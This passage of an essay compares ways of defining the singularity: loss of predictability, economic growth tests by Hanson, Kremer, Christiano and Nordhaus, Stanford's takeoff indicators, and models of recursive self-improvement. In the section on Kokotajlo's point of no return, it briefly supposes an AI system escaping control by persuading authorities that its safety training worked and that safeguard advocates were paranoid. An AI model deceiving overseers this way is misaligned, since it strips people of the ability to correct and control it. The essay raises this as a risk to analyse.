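Bostrom, in his comments on Vinge's idea, thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because it tended "to create a mental block". He also pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim, since it means that we don't know much about the world after the singularity and that we can't find out. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not tell which present actions would help.

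Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable if many independent agents competed. Most ambitiously, he argued that people would choose the values of the first superintelligence, that it would keep those values, and that its technology would allow it to remake the world to suit them. He concluded that, to forecast the distant future, we should ask what the most influential people will value when someone builds the first superintelligence. He called this the track hypothesis, because each plausible set of values is like a track that leads to a particular end state.

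The weak point is the assumption that the builders will give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake, but if such mistakes are common, the builders' values are a poor guide to the machine's. He also admitted that even if we knew a superintelligence would maximize pleasure, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter does that, or to imagine life in such a world. But if the track hypothesis is roughly right, creating a greater mind would, oddly for a criterion based on loss of predictability, make the distant future more predictable than it is today, when many governments and companies pull in different directions and keep changing their aims.

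The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the commentators, argued that physics limits even a superintelligence, which probably can't send signals faster than light and can't build a device that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists proved the second limit in 1982 using facts they had known since the 1920s, so we can discover limits on future machines without knowing how those machines work. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could forecast social and political institutions, but he noted that forecasting them is hard in our own society too.

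Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of people facing posthumans with goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, which people are capable of. He thought that a mind with general language and good knowledge of other minds could understand much about more capable minds, at least if someone explained the details. In his view, the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, with no sharp horizon. He also complained that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for trying to look further, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

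In the open discussion that followed, Hal Finney argued that even the comparison with insects fails to show that we would be helpless. A butterfly's instincts amount to a crude model of the world in which people are large animals to avoid, and that model often works. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. By the same reasoning, we might predict the aspects of posthuman behaviour that our concepts can describe. This is not very reassuring, because the butterfly cannot use its model to predict that a farmer will spray the field.

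Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's, but which drew on extraordinarily good intuition. He also said that in a soft takeoff, it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like. Bostrom rejected unpredictability as a criterion for a similar reason.

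Vinge still defended the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is easier to believe than "unknowable", but it is a different sort of claim, because it concerns understanding rather than prediction. The beginner can predict her defeat without understanding how it will happen. Hanson found it hard to object to the new wording and said the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now are hard to imagine, but Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

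Vinge then wrote that his two points left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. This is a little unfair, since "less understandable" partly describes the kind of change.

### Who predicts, and how far ahead

Loss of predictability alone admits too many trivial cases to be a good criterion. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gives the example of people in the tenth century, who could not know what people in the twenty-first would be able to do. Earlier generations also did not foresee the industrial economy. An advocate of the criterion could accept that industrialization was a singularity, but would then have to accept many others. A large nuclear war would also make most existing forecasts useless, even though no one had created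 a more intelligent mind.

Loss of predictability is also an unreliable sign of the transformation. If a superintelligence remade the world just as Bostrom expected, no singularity would have happened by this criterion, even though almost everything about human life might have changed.

Dating the singularity is harder still, because the future becomes unpredictable to different people at different times. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, and he thought the future had already become unpredictable for most people. In the open discussion, Michael Lorrey regarded the singularity as the horizon of a person's vision, and he expected that vision to improve as people amplified their own intelligence. He concluded that the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" and nobody ever reaches it.

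To illustrate when he would be right, suppose that forecasters in 2000 can say something useful about the next 40 years, and that this range shrinks by 12 years every two decades.

| Year of the forecast | Years that forecasters can see ahead | Where they place the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 40 | 2040 |
| 2020 | 28 | 2048 |
| 2040 | 16 | 2056 |
| 2060 | 4 | 2064 |

The wall gets closer to forecasters, but its date also moves later. In 2040, the date their predecessors gave for the wall, forecasters can see another 16 years ahead. They still reach it in 2066, when a range shrinking at this rate falls to zero. If the range halved every two decades instead, it would never reach zero, and Lorrey would be right. His case would be even stronger if people's foresight improved, or if greater minds made forecasts for us and explained them.

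A correspondent called den Otter replied to Lorrey that the singularity is a real event at a fixed time if it begins when superintelligence emerges, and that this is a more useful way to think of it. That is true, but defining the singularity this way abandons unpredictability as the criterion and brings back the problem of telling when a machine counts as superintelligent.

One could instead keep the criterion and fix how far ahead forecasters must predict. For example, the singularity might be the date from which the best forecasters, predicting the answers to a list of important questions five years ahead, do no better than someone who assigns every answer the same probability. In the table, this happens in 2058. People would have to agree in advance on the questions and on whether forecasters may use AI, but after that the date would not depend on how strange the world seemed to anyone.

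This version gives some warning, because people could watch the range shrink for decades beforehand. They could not confirm the date until 2063, when the five-year forecasts made in 2058 could be checked, and by then the range would be down to about two years. They also could not tell the cause from a shrinking range, since forecasters might be doing worse because of a more intelligent mind or because of a war. And if the trigger surprises even the researchers involved, which Vinge thought possible, the range might not shrink gradually.

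### What measures of speed leave out

Change can be fast but predictable, or slow but hard to predict. Hanson's economy of copied minds doubles in months, yet he could say in advance what would happen to wages and to the number of minds. In Sandberg's linear takeover, machines improve at a steady rate, so a measure of speed would not show the point at which they might begin to make the decisions that people used to make, for reasons that people can't follow.

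The criterion captures a change in who makes the decisions. In Yudkowsky's summary of the event-horizon school's modest claim, human brains have produced all social and technological progress for the last hundred thousand years. Our models of society implicitly rely on this. Someone in 1700 could not have foreseen the railway but could have predicted that people in 1900 would still marry, borrow money and quarrel over land. Vinge can therefore say that we would misjudge future tools, as earlier generations did, and also whoever uses them.

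Hanson could fairly answer that parts of economics apply to any agents that compete for scarce resources, whatever their minds are like. But economics is much better at predicting how agents will pursue their aims than what those aims will be. A pension planner who learns that the economy will grow three times as fast as she assumed can change one number in her model, but if she learns that minds with unfamiliar aims will run the companies and set the wages, she may not know which parts of the model to keep.

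## Rapid economic growth as the criterion

The growth rate is the number that the pension planner can easily change, and some writers would define the singularity by it alone. Total output is the market value of everything people produce, so it covers every industry, and statisticians already estimate it. With this criterion, nobody has to decide whether a company is a mind, or how to weigh skill at negotiation against skill at mathematics. A machine that proved theorems without affecting anything people buy would add almost nothing to output, however intelligent it was.

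Hanson defends this use of the word in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He defines a singularity as an overwhelming break with earlier trends, followed by very rapid change. He counts the Industrial Revolution as one, and probably the start of farming, though neither required a mind more intelligent than ours. He expects the next singularity to come from something that replaces or greatly improves human labour, as his emulation economy would, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

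### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He assumed that history consists of a few growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time, and that a faster mode occasionally overtakes the old one. His preferred model gives the following results.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Starts to dominate |
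|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Another number in the model sets how sharp each switch is. It came out at 2.4 for farming, which means a sudden switch, and 0.094 for industry, which means a very gradual one. Hanson argues that the switch to farming was sudden because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while the switch to industry was gradual because better farming released workers for industry and better industry improved farming.

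He also tried adding four exponential curves together, which gave doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year curve has no obvious historical meaning and seems only to smooth the switch to industry.

In the preferred model, each new mode shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 140 to 250. If the next one did the same, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The later version of the paper, Hanson (2000), is more cautious, saying that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. (The *Spectrum* article starts from a doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. It gives a new doubling time of a week to a month, but the division gives about three weeks to three months.)

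The forecast is based on three earlier switches, and the first, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations, isn't a change in economic output. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-curve model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold because it put the switch to industry around 2060. It still estimated the industrial doubling time almost correctly.

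In the model Hanson prefers, growth is between 5% and 6% a year, halfway between the farming and industrial rates, at the date when industry starts to dominate. World output was growing at about 3% a year around 2020. The model therefore seems to date even the present acceleration too early.

### Kremer's model

Other economists see one continuous acceleration where Hanson sees separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains it with two relations between population and technology. The first starts from an equation for output:

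Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land, which is fixed. Because α is less than 1, twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much, so income per person falls. Kremer follows Malthus in assuming that population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when income is below it. Better technology therefore increases the population, while income per person stays the same.

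The second relation concerns ideas. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large has twice as many inventors, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then grows at the rate g·p, where g is the research productivity of one person. Putting the two relations together gives

growth rate of population = g·p ÷ (1 − α)

This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of 2 as in the earlier table. If land's share, 1 − α, is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

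His figures fit this quite well for much of history. Between 1700 and 1960 the world's population rose about fivefold, from 610 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about sixfold, from 0.33% to 2.0%. He also found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. But by 1980 the population had reached 4.45 billion and its growth rate had fallen to 1.8%. In his fuller model, population growth eventually falls because people above a certain income have fewer children as they get richer.

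Simply extending the curve would have given badly wrong forecasts. Hanson mentions a 1960 paper that fitted a hyperbola to human population, and whose title gave Friday 13 November 2026 as "Doomsday", the date when the number of people would become infinite. Hanson's own best-fitting hyperbola for output reaches infinity in 2004. Its average error is 10%, compared with 1.7% for his three modes, though the modes also have more adjustable parameters.

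It is still unclear whether economic growth has moved through distinct modes or accelerated continuously. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the lengths of successive doublings of world output since AD 0 as about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and describes the acceleration as gradual. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* allows for either explanation. The data are little help in deciding between them, because Hanson and Christiano both rely on figures by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who estimated early output from early population. Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy also traces Hanson's series mainly to DeLong.

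### Could machines restart the acceleration?

In Kremer's model, growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer led to extra people. Machines that could do human work might restore this feedback, because their owners could use extra output to build more of them. Davidson makes this argument in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. If capital (machines, buildings and software) can substitute very effectively for labour, more capital produces more output, which pays for still more capital. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year.

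The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these models depend on a "knife-edge" assumption. Once machines do all the work, output depends on capital raised to some power. As in the earlier table of exponents, output reaches infinity only if that power is above 1. If it is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow growth.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite output, but growth can be rapid without output ever becoming infinite. Suppose the power is 0.9, people invest a constant share of output, and capital at first grows by 30% a year. Its growth rate halves only when capital is about 1,000 times as large. So an economy with diminishing returns could still have several decades of very rapid growth.

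### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using world output to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He applies the same idea to other periods, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The test measures how suddenly growth speeds up. Christiano regards output as a good indicator of other large effects of AI, including military advantages.

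It helps to convert doubling times into growth rates.

| Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

"Slow" is relative here, since doubling output in four years requires about six times today's growth rate. The next table shows two economies that both start at 100 and double in the fifth year.

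| Year | Growth on path A | Output | Growth on path B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 120 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 144 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 173 | 5% | 111 |
| 4 | 20% | 207 | 8% | 120 |
| 5 | 100% | 415 | 100% | 241 |

Path A is slow because output doubles by the end of year 4, before the one-year doubling starts. Path B is fast because output rises by only 20% by then. Output on path B also more than doubles from the start of year 2 to the end of year 5, but that period includes the one-year doubling, so it can't count as an earlier warning.

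AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for past growth that would count as fast by this standard. For each doubling in estimates of world output, it checks whether output had already doubled in at most four times as long. It finds two cases where output had not. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less, but the records for that period are sparse.

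Both cases fall around the spread of farming. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow because no doubling in Christiano's list takes less than a third as long as the one before. This agrees with Hanson's account of a sharp switch to farming and a smooth switch to industry, but AI Impacts' estimates also come mostly from DeLong, so the agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

AI Impacts also discusses a historical case that shows how the test could give a false alarm. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. This isn't technically an exception, because of an earlier doubling, but part of the growth was recovery from a fall in output between 1100 and 1300. Output could also grow rapidly after a nuclear war, as people repair factories and go back to work. A growth criterion can exclude such recoveries by counting only output above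 its previous peak.

### Growth that never explodes

Christiano's test gives no result for a world in which output never doubles in a single year. Matthew Barnett, who compiled a list of definitions of takeoff, uses "no takeoff" for the belief that growth will never become very fast, with a rough threshold of 30% a year. He distinguishes this belief from the claim that people will never build superintelligent computers, so someone could expect such computers but no takeoff. He names the philosopher Will MacAskill as a sceptic about takeoff. One reason for scepticism is that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite computers and the internet.

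If a superintelligence arrived and the economy kept growing at 3% a year, that would count as a singularity under the greater-mind criterion but not under the growth criterion. An economist could reasonably say that not much had happened, though this would be harder to defend if the superintelligence had also taken over the government.

Any fixed threshold also leaves out some very large changes. An economy that grew by 25% a year would never meet a threshold of 30% annual growth, let alone one of doubling in a year, yet after ten years it would be more than nine times as large. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, sets the threshold at 20%, so by his standard this economy would already be in a singularity. Because the thresholds are public, a reader can at least see why two economists disagree about such a case.

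### Output may move too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI Impacts' search for precedents, argues that growth is a poor guide to the event we should care about most. He calls it the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come years before or after output accelerates.

Kokotajlo argues that faster growth would be an effect of AI and would take time to appear, because companies would have to design and test products, build factories and displace competitors. Loss of control would also be an effect of AI, but it might need different abilities and take less time. He imagines a very smart system that costs a million dollars a day to run. It would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction could afford to use it as chief strategist.

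An AI system that wanted to escape control might need even less. It could persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Governments might also keep their best systems secret during a cold war, and those systems would then have little effect on the market.

Kokotajlo points to European colonization as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but on his reading world output was still near its old trend and did not accelerate noticeably until around 1850. People outside Europe who waited for that acceleration before responding would have responded far too late.

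One reply is that the growth of the leading countries would have given an earlier signal. In estimates from the Maddison Project, a collection of historical economic data, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepts that the most advanced country is a better guide than the whole world. But the signal depends heavily on which country we watch. Spain conquered Mexico, yet its annual population growth rose only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

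Markets might react before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. Kokotajlo also thinks the share prices of AI companies would be a better measure than world output, though still not a very good one. These prices would help only if investors expected the change, and they may not know what is happening inside a secret government project.

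Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn and whether many groups have similar systems. These questions are more useful for preventing a disaster, but they are much harder to answer with a date, and people could argue for years about whether a particular failure was serious enough to count.

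His objection is strongest against using growth as a warning. Growth still works well for dating an economic transformation afterwards, and people might need to know that date even if they had already lost control.

### Regulation, bottlenecks and prices

A machine can be capable of transforming the economy and still have little effect because the law restricts its use. If AI systems diagnosed illness better than doctors, but a doctor still had to examine every patient and sign every prescription, the number of patients treated would hardly rise. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, avoids this problem by defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. This is closer to what machines can do, but growth under hypothetical laws can't be measured, so the definition loses the main advantage of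 using output as the criterion.

Bottlenecks can hold back growth even without regulation. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, observes that consumers need physical goods such as food, and that most production needs labour, energy and natural resources as well as information. He argues that the effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs in production and other goods in what people buy.

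If productivity grows by 50% a year in information industries and by 1% everywhere else, overall growth is roughly the average of the two rates, weighted by what people spend on each sector.

| Share of spending on information | Overall growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 25.5% |

A more intelligent mind could appear whether growth rises or falls, since growth depends partly on how people respond to cheaper information. If they spend a larger share of their money on it, growth rises and can pass Nordhaus's 20% threshold. If they spend a smaller share because they need only a limited amount, growth falls towards 1%, even though the information industries are improving as fast as ever.

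A defender of the growth criterion can reply that it is meant to reflect such bottlenecks. If food, houses and medical care remain as scarce as before, most people's lives have changed less than the progress of computers would suggest. Advanced machines might also remove the bottlenecks by doing physical work. The reply is fair for goods that people buy, but the criterion could miss a machine that had great political influence without lowering the price of a house.

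The value of AI is hard to measure. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the objection that AI could improve gradually for years without visibly affecting total output until shortly before it took over most work. Christiano answered with a simple model that adds AI output to human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces about as much as all humans do. Total output has already roughly doubled over the four years before that.

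The table extends his calculation to other speeds and assumes that human output grows by 3% a year.

| AI output each year | AI output as a share of human output when the one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output in the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 | 194% | × 3.1 | Slow |
| × 3 | 97% | × 2.2 | Slow |
| × 4 | 49% | × 1.7 | Fast |
| × 10 | 12% | × 1.3 | Fast |

AI progress is perfectly smooth in every row, so the objection is correct that a fast takeoff on Christiano's test doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. Takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows a little more than threefold each year. Christiano thought it was growing faster than that when he wrote, but he expected it to slow because people and machines would be worth more together than apart, and because companies would need time to build computers and run experiments. He put the chance of a fast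 takeoff at 40–50%, up from 30% earlier.

Christiano also conceded that some measures of output would probably show a fast takeoff, while other plausible measures would show a slow one. The main difficulty is how to value AI research done by machines. If a million AI systems are designing their successors and have sold nothing yet, an accountant could value their work at its cost, at the wages of human researchers or at the profit that investors expect from it. Two economists with the same facts could therefore disagree about whether a takeoff was fast or slow by Christiano's definition.

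National output also leaves out the value of free products. Nordhaus gives the example of a smartphone that includes a flashlight, a map and a weather forecast at no extra charge. An economy could therefore be growing faster than the official figures suggest. Free products seem unlikely to hide growth of 100% a year, but they could make it harder to notice when growth first rises by a few percentage points.

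### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus worked out what signs should appear in an economy where information technology takes over production, then looked for them in American data. Six of his seven tests concern production.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with no acceleration | Negative |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Its share of the whole economy rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
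| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The annual decline slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

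His seventh test, whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the products of fast-improving industries, was also negative. He then extended the two positive trends. In his model, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income, which would happen around 2100. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach that point.

These dates deserve little weight. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive, and a linear projection is poorly suited to predicting an acceleration. If machines could suddenly do most jobs, capital's share might rise much faster than half a point a year. The negative results are better evidence, but they are evidence only that no singularity was under way in the data he had, most of which ended between 2012 and 2014.

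The tests also favour one theory of what a singularity would be like. Nordhaus expects wages to rise rapidly for most plausible parameter values in his model, but in Hanson's emulation economy wages fall along with the price of machines. Falling wages would therefore count against a singularity for Nordhaus but in favour of one for Hanson. Measurement is less of a problem for the two positive tests, because they compare amounts of money and don't require adjusting prices for better quality.

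### Stanford's monthly indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates and extends the tests, following 12 indicators and revising the results every month. It keeps three signs from the 2021 version of Nordhaus's list: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. The lab leaves out two others, the ease of replacing labour with capital and the productivity that official accounts miss, because they are hard to measure regularly.

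It also drops the ratio of capital to output, on which the two sides disagree in theory. Nordhaus expects the ratio to rise as machines multiply, while the Stanford researchers expect it to fall eventually because each unit of capital should produce more and more. The Stanford researchers also added indicators such as interest rates, energy use and output growth itself.

For each indicator, the researchers first fit a straight trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of unusually high or low values to persist. They then simulate many histories in which the indicator stays around its 2010 level, to see how far it might drift by chance. Finally, they compare the average over the last year of real data with the simulated results. A value in the top 5% is strong evidence of a takeoff, and one in the next 15% is mild evidence. A value in the bottom 20% is evidence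 against a takeoff, and anything in between is neutral.

These were the results in June 2026.

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity, in labour productivity and in primary energy use; the real interest rate; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain |
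| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". If nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect about 2.4 of the 12 indicators to show mild or strong evidence by chance, and five did. Several of the indicators measure related things and tend to move together, so these five results are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. The two strong results also continue upward trends from before 2019. The researchers deliberately count such persistence as evidence by comparing each indicator with its 2010 level, so a strong result may not reflect any recent effect of AI.

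Output matters most under the growth criterion, and its growth remained around its historical average. The indicators describe the American economy, while Christiano's test concerns the whole world, so a takeoff that began elsewhere might not appear in them at first. If the American economy followed path A, growth of 20% would be obvious within the first year or so, well before the one-year doubling began. On path B, the first clear signal would be the 8% growth of year 4, and the doubling would already have started by the time statisticians had data for that full year.

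## Recursive self-improvement as the criterion

Some writers care most about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. For them, the singularity is this process or begins with it. A laboratory uses its best model for research, the research produces a better model, and that model gets through more research than the last one. Growth statistics could miss this, because a company whose AI systems are designing better ones may have nothing new to sell for months. Good's argument contains this loop but starts it with a machine that already surpasses everyone. The loop can also start before any machine surpasses anyone, as long as the machine is useful in the laboratory.

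Some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" more strictly than others. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies it even where people still do almost all of the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out. This broad usage suits his aim of finding out what separates a fizzle from an explosion.

### Reinvesting intelligence

An ordinary economy also has a feedback loop, since people invest their profits in machines that earn further profits. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, nevertheless calls the intelligence explosion "not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup". His example is Hanson's economy of emulations, whose output doubles within months. Hanson's equations have no variable for a mind smarter than any existing person, or for that mind's ability to invent one smarter still.

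Farming, science and computers all brought gains that later generations built on, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge the human brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic algorithms for thought. An AI system might be able to improve its own equivalents of all three. On this argument, past growth rates are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, because they come from a time when the thinkers themselves stayed the same.

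Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, though he says he does not intend an argument by analogy. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms, and k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same k on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

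For an AI system, k is the return on reinvested thinking. It would be low if results grew only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose 1,000 units of work return log 1,000, or 3, units. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the return to log 1,003, or about 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. With k slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up an economy that already grows exponentially. An explosion requires k well above 1 and quick returns.

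### Three loops with different delays

The speed of the returns depends on what the AI system improves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a loop in software from two in hardware. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
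|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other programs | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> times |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup> times |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. They expect companies to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and the companies have direct access to their own working methods. Robots that mine the materials and build the factories would come last.

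The loops could produce three kinds of explosion. Software alone might be enough to cause one. If it isn't, software and chip technology together might be, with a 75% chance of acceleration. Adding chip production raises the chance to 90%. Chip production is the slowest loop but the most dependable, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, while nobody knows how much progress would come from doubling research.

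The recursive self-improvement criterion makes it hard to give the singularity a single date. In one scenario that the paper describes as fairly plausible, effective compute grows a thousandfold in a rapid software explosion, and progress then slows down. Explosions that involve hardware begin later, fairly slowly, and eventually become extremely fast. A historian could date the singularity to the software explosion because it came first, or to the later explosions because they went further. The paper does not settle this choice, since it sets no speed at which progress becomes an explosion and describes any such definition as fairly arbitrary.

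### How strong the loop must be

Ord starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research by people:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.52 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, the effect that Thorstad compared to fishing in a pond. If β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 24% when the number of researchers is fixed.

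Now suppose that AI systems can do the research as well as people. The amount of research labour then depends on the computing power available, C, and on how efficiently the AI systems use it. Recent writers let A stand for this efficiency, so that

L = C · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, the speed of progress is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Efficiency grows exponentially when λ equals β. When λ is larger, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

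With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. Doubling the efficiency doubles the labour, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.52, but ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.76. The growth rate therefore rises by 15% with each doubling. Reversing the two values gives an exponent of 0.8, and the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year in every case.

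| λ | β | Exponent | 4 times | 16 times | About 1,000 times | About a million times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 years | 5 years | 20 years | 101 years | never |

The fastest laboratory completes its second doubling only about three months before the slowest. Ten years after the start, the fastest has long since passed the point where its equation gives infinity, while the slowest has improved less than a hundredfold.

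Davidson and colleagues base their odds on the same threshold, saying that progress accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. In Jones's model, each doubling of labour eventually brings λ/β doublings of efficiency, which is 1.5 in the top row of the table and 0.67 in the bottom row. Davidson and colleagues report an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The top and bottom rows both fall within that range, so roughly even odds of acceleration seem reasonable.

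Ord holds computing power constant because he assumes that it grows much more slowly than efficiency. That assumption is less reasonable in the bottom row. If computing power doubles every year, efficiency settles into doubling every six months instead of continuing to slow down. So even a loop too weak to accelerate by itself can add twice as much growth as the new chips do.

### More labour or better minds

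In these equations, A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number twice as fast, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. Ord points out that the model therefore describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion of labour, rather than Good's intelligence explosion. The result would resemble the million copies of an average researcher, multiplied repeatedly, so A could go to infinity without meeting the greater-mind criterion.

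He still thinks the model may be useful as a lower bound. AI researchers could at any stage try to make their successors more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably combines both kinds of improvement. But much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord warns that performance may level off on tasks without such a check. Even unlimited effective compute might then leave AI systems worse than people at some things. Research judgement could be one of them, since no program can check whether a project is worth continuing, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at judging this.

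Modelling efficiency avoids the need to measure intelligence. As with chess ratings, the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another, but Ord shows that the choice of scale often doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity. If a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. A scale with a maximum is an exception, so some measures can reach infinity without much happening.

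Consider a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes.

| Tasks done correctly | Tasks per mistake, on average |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column reaches infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at those tasks, which would help its users but would not end human history. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. Even a system with an infinite time horizon might lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

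### Faster than exponential, but always finite

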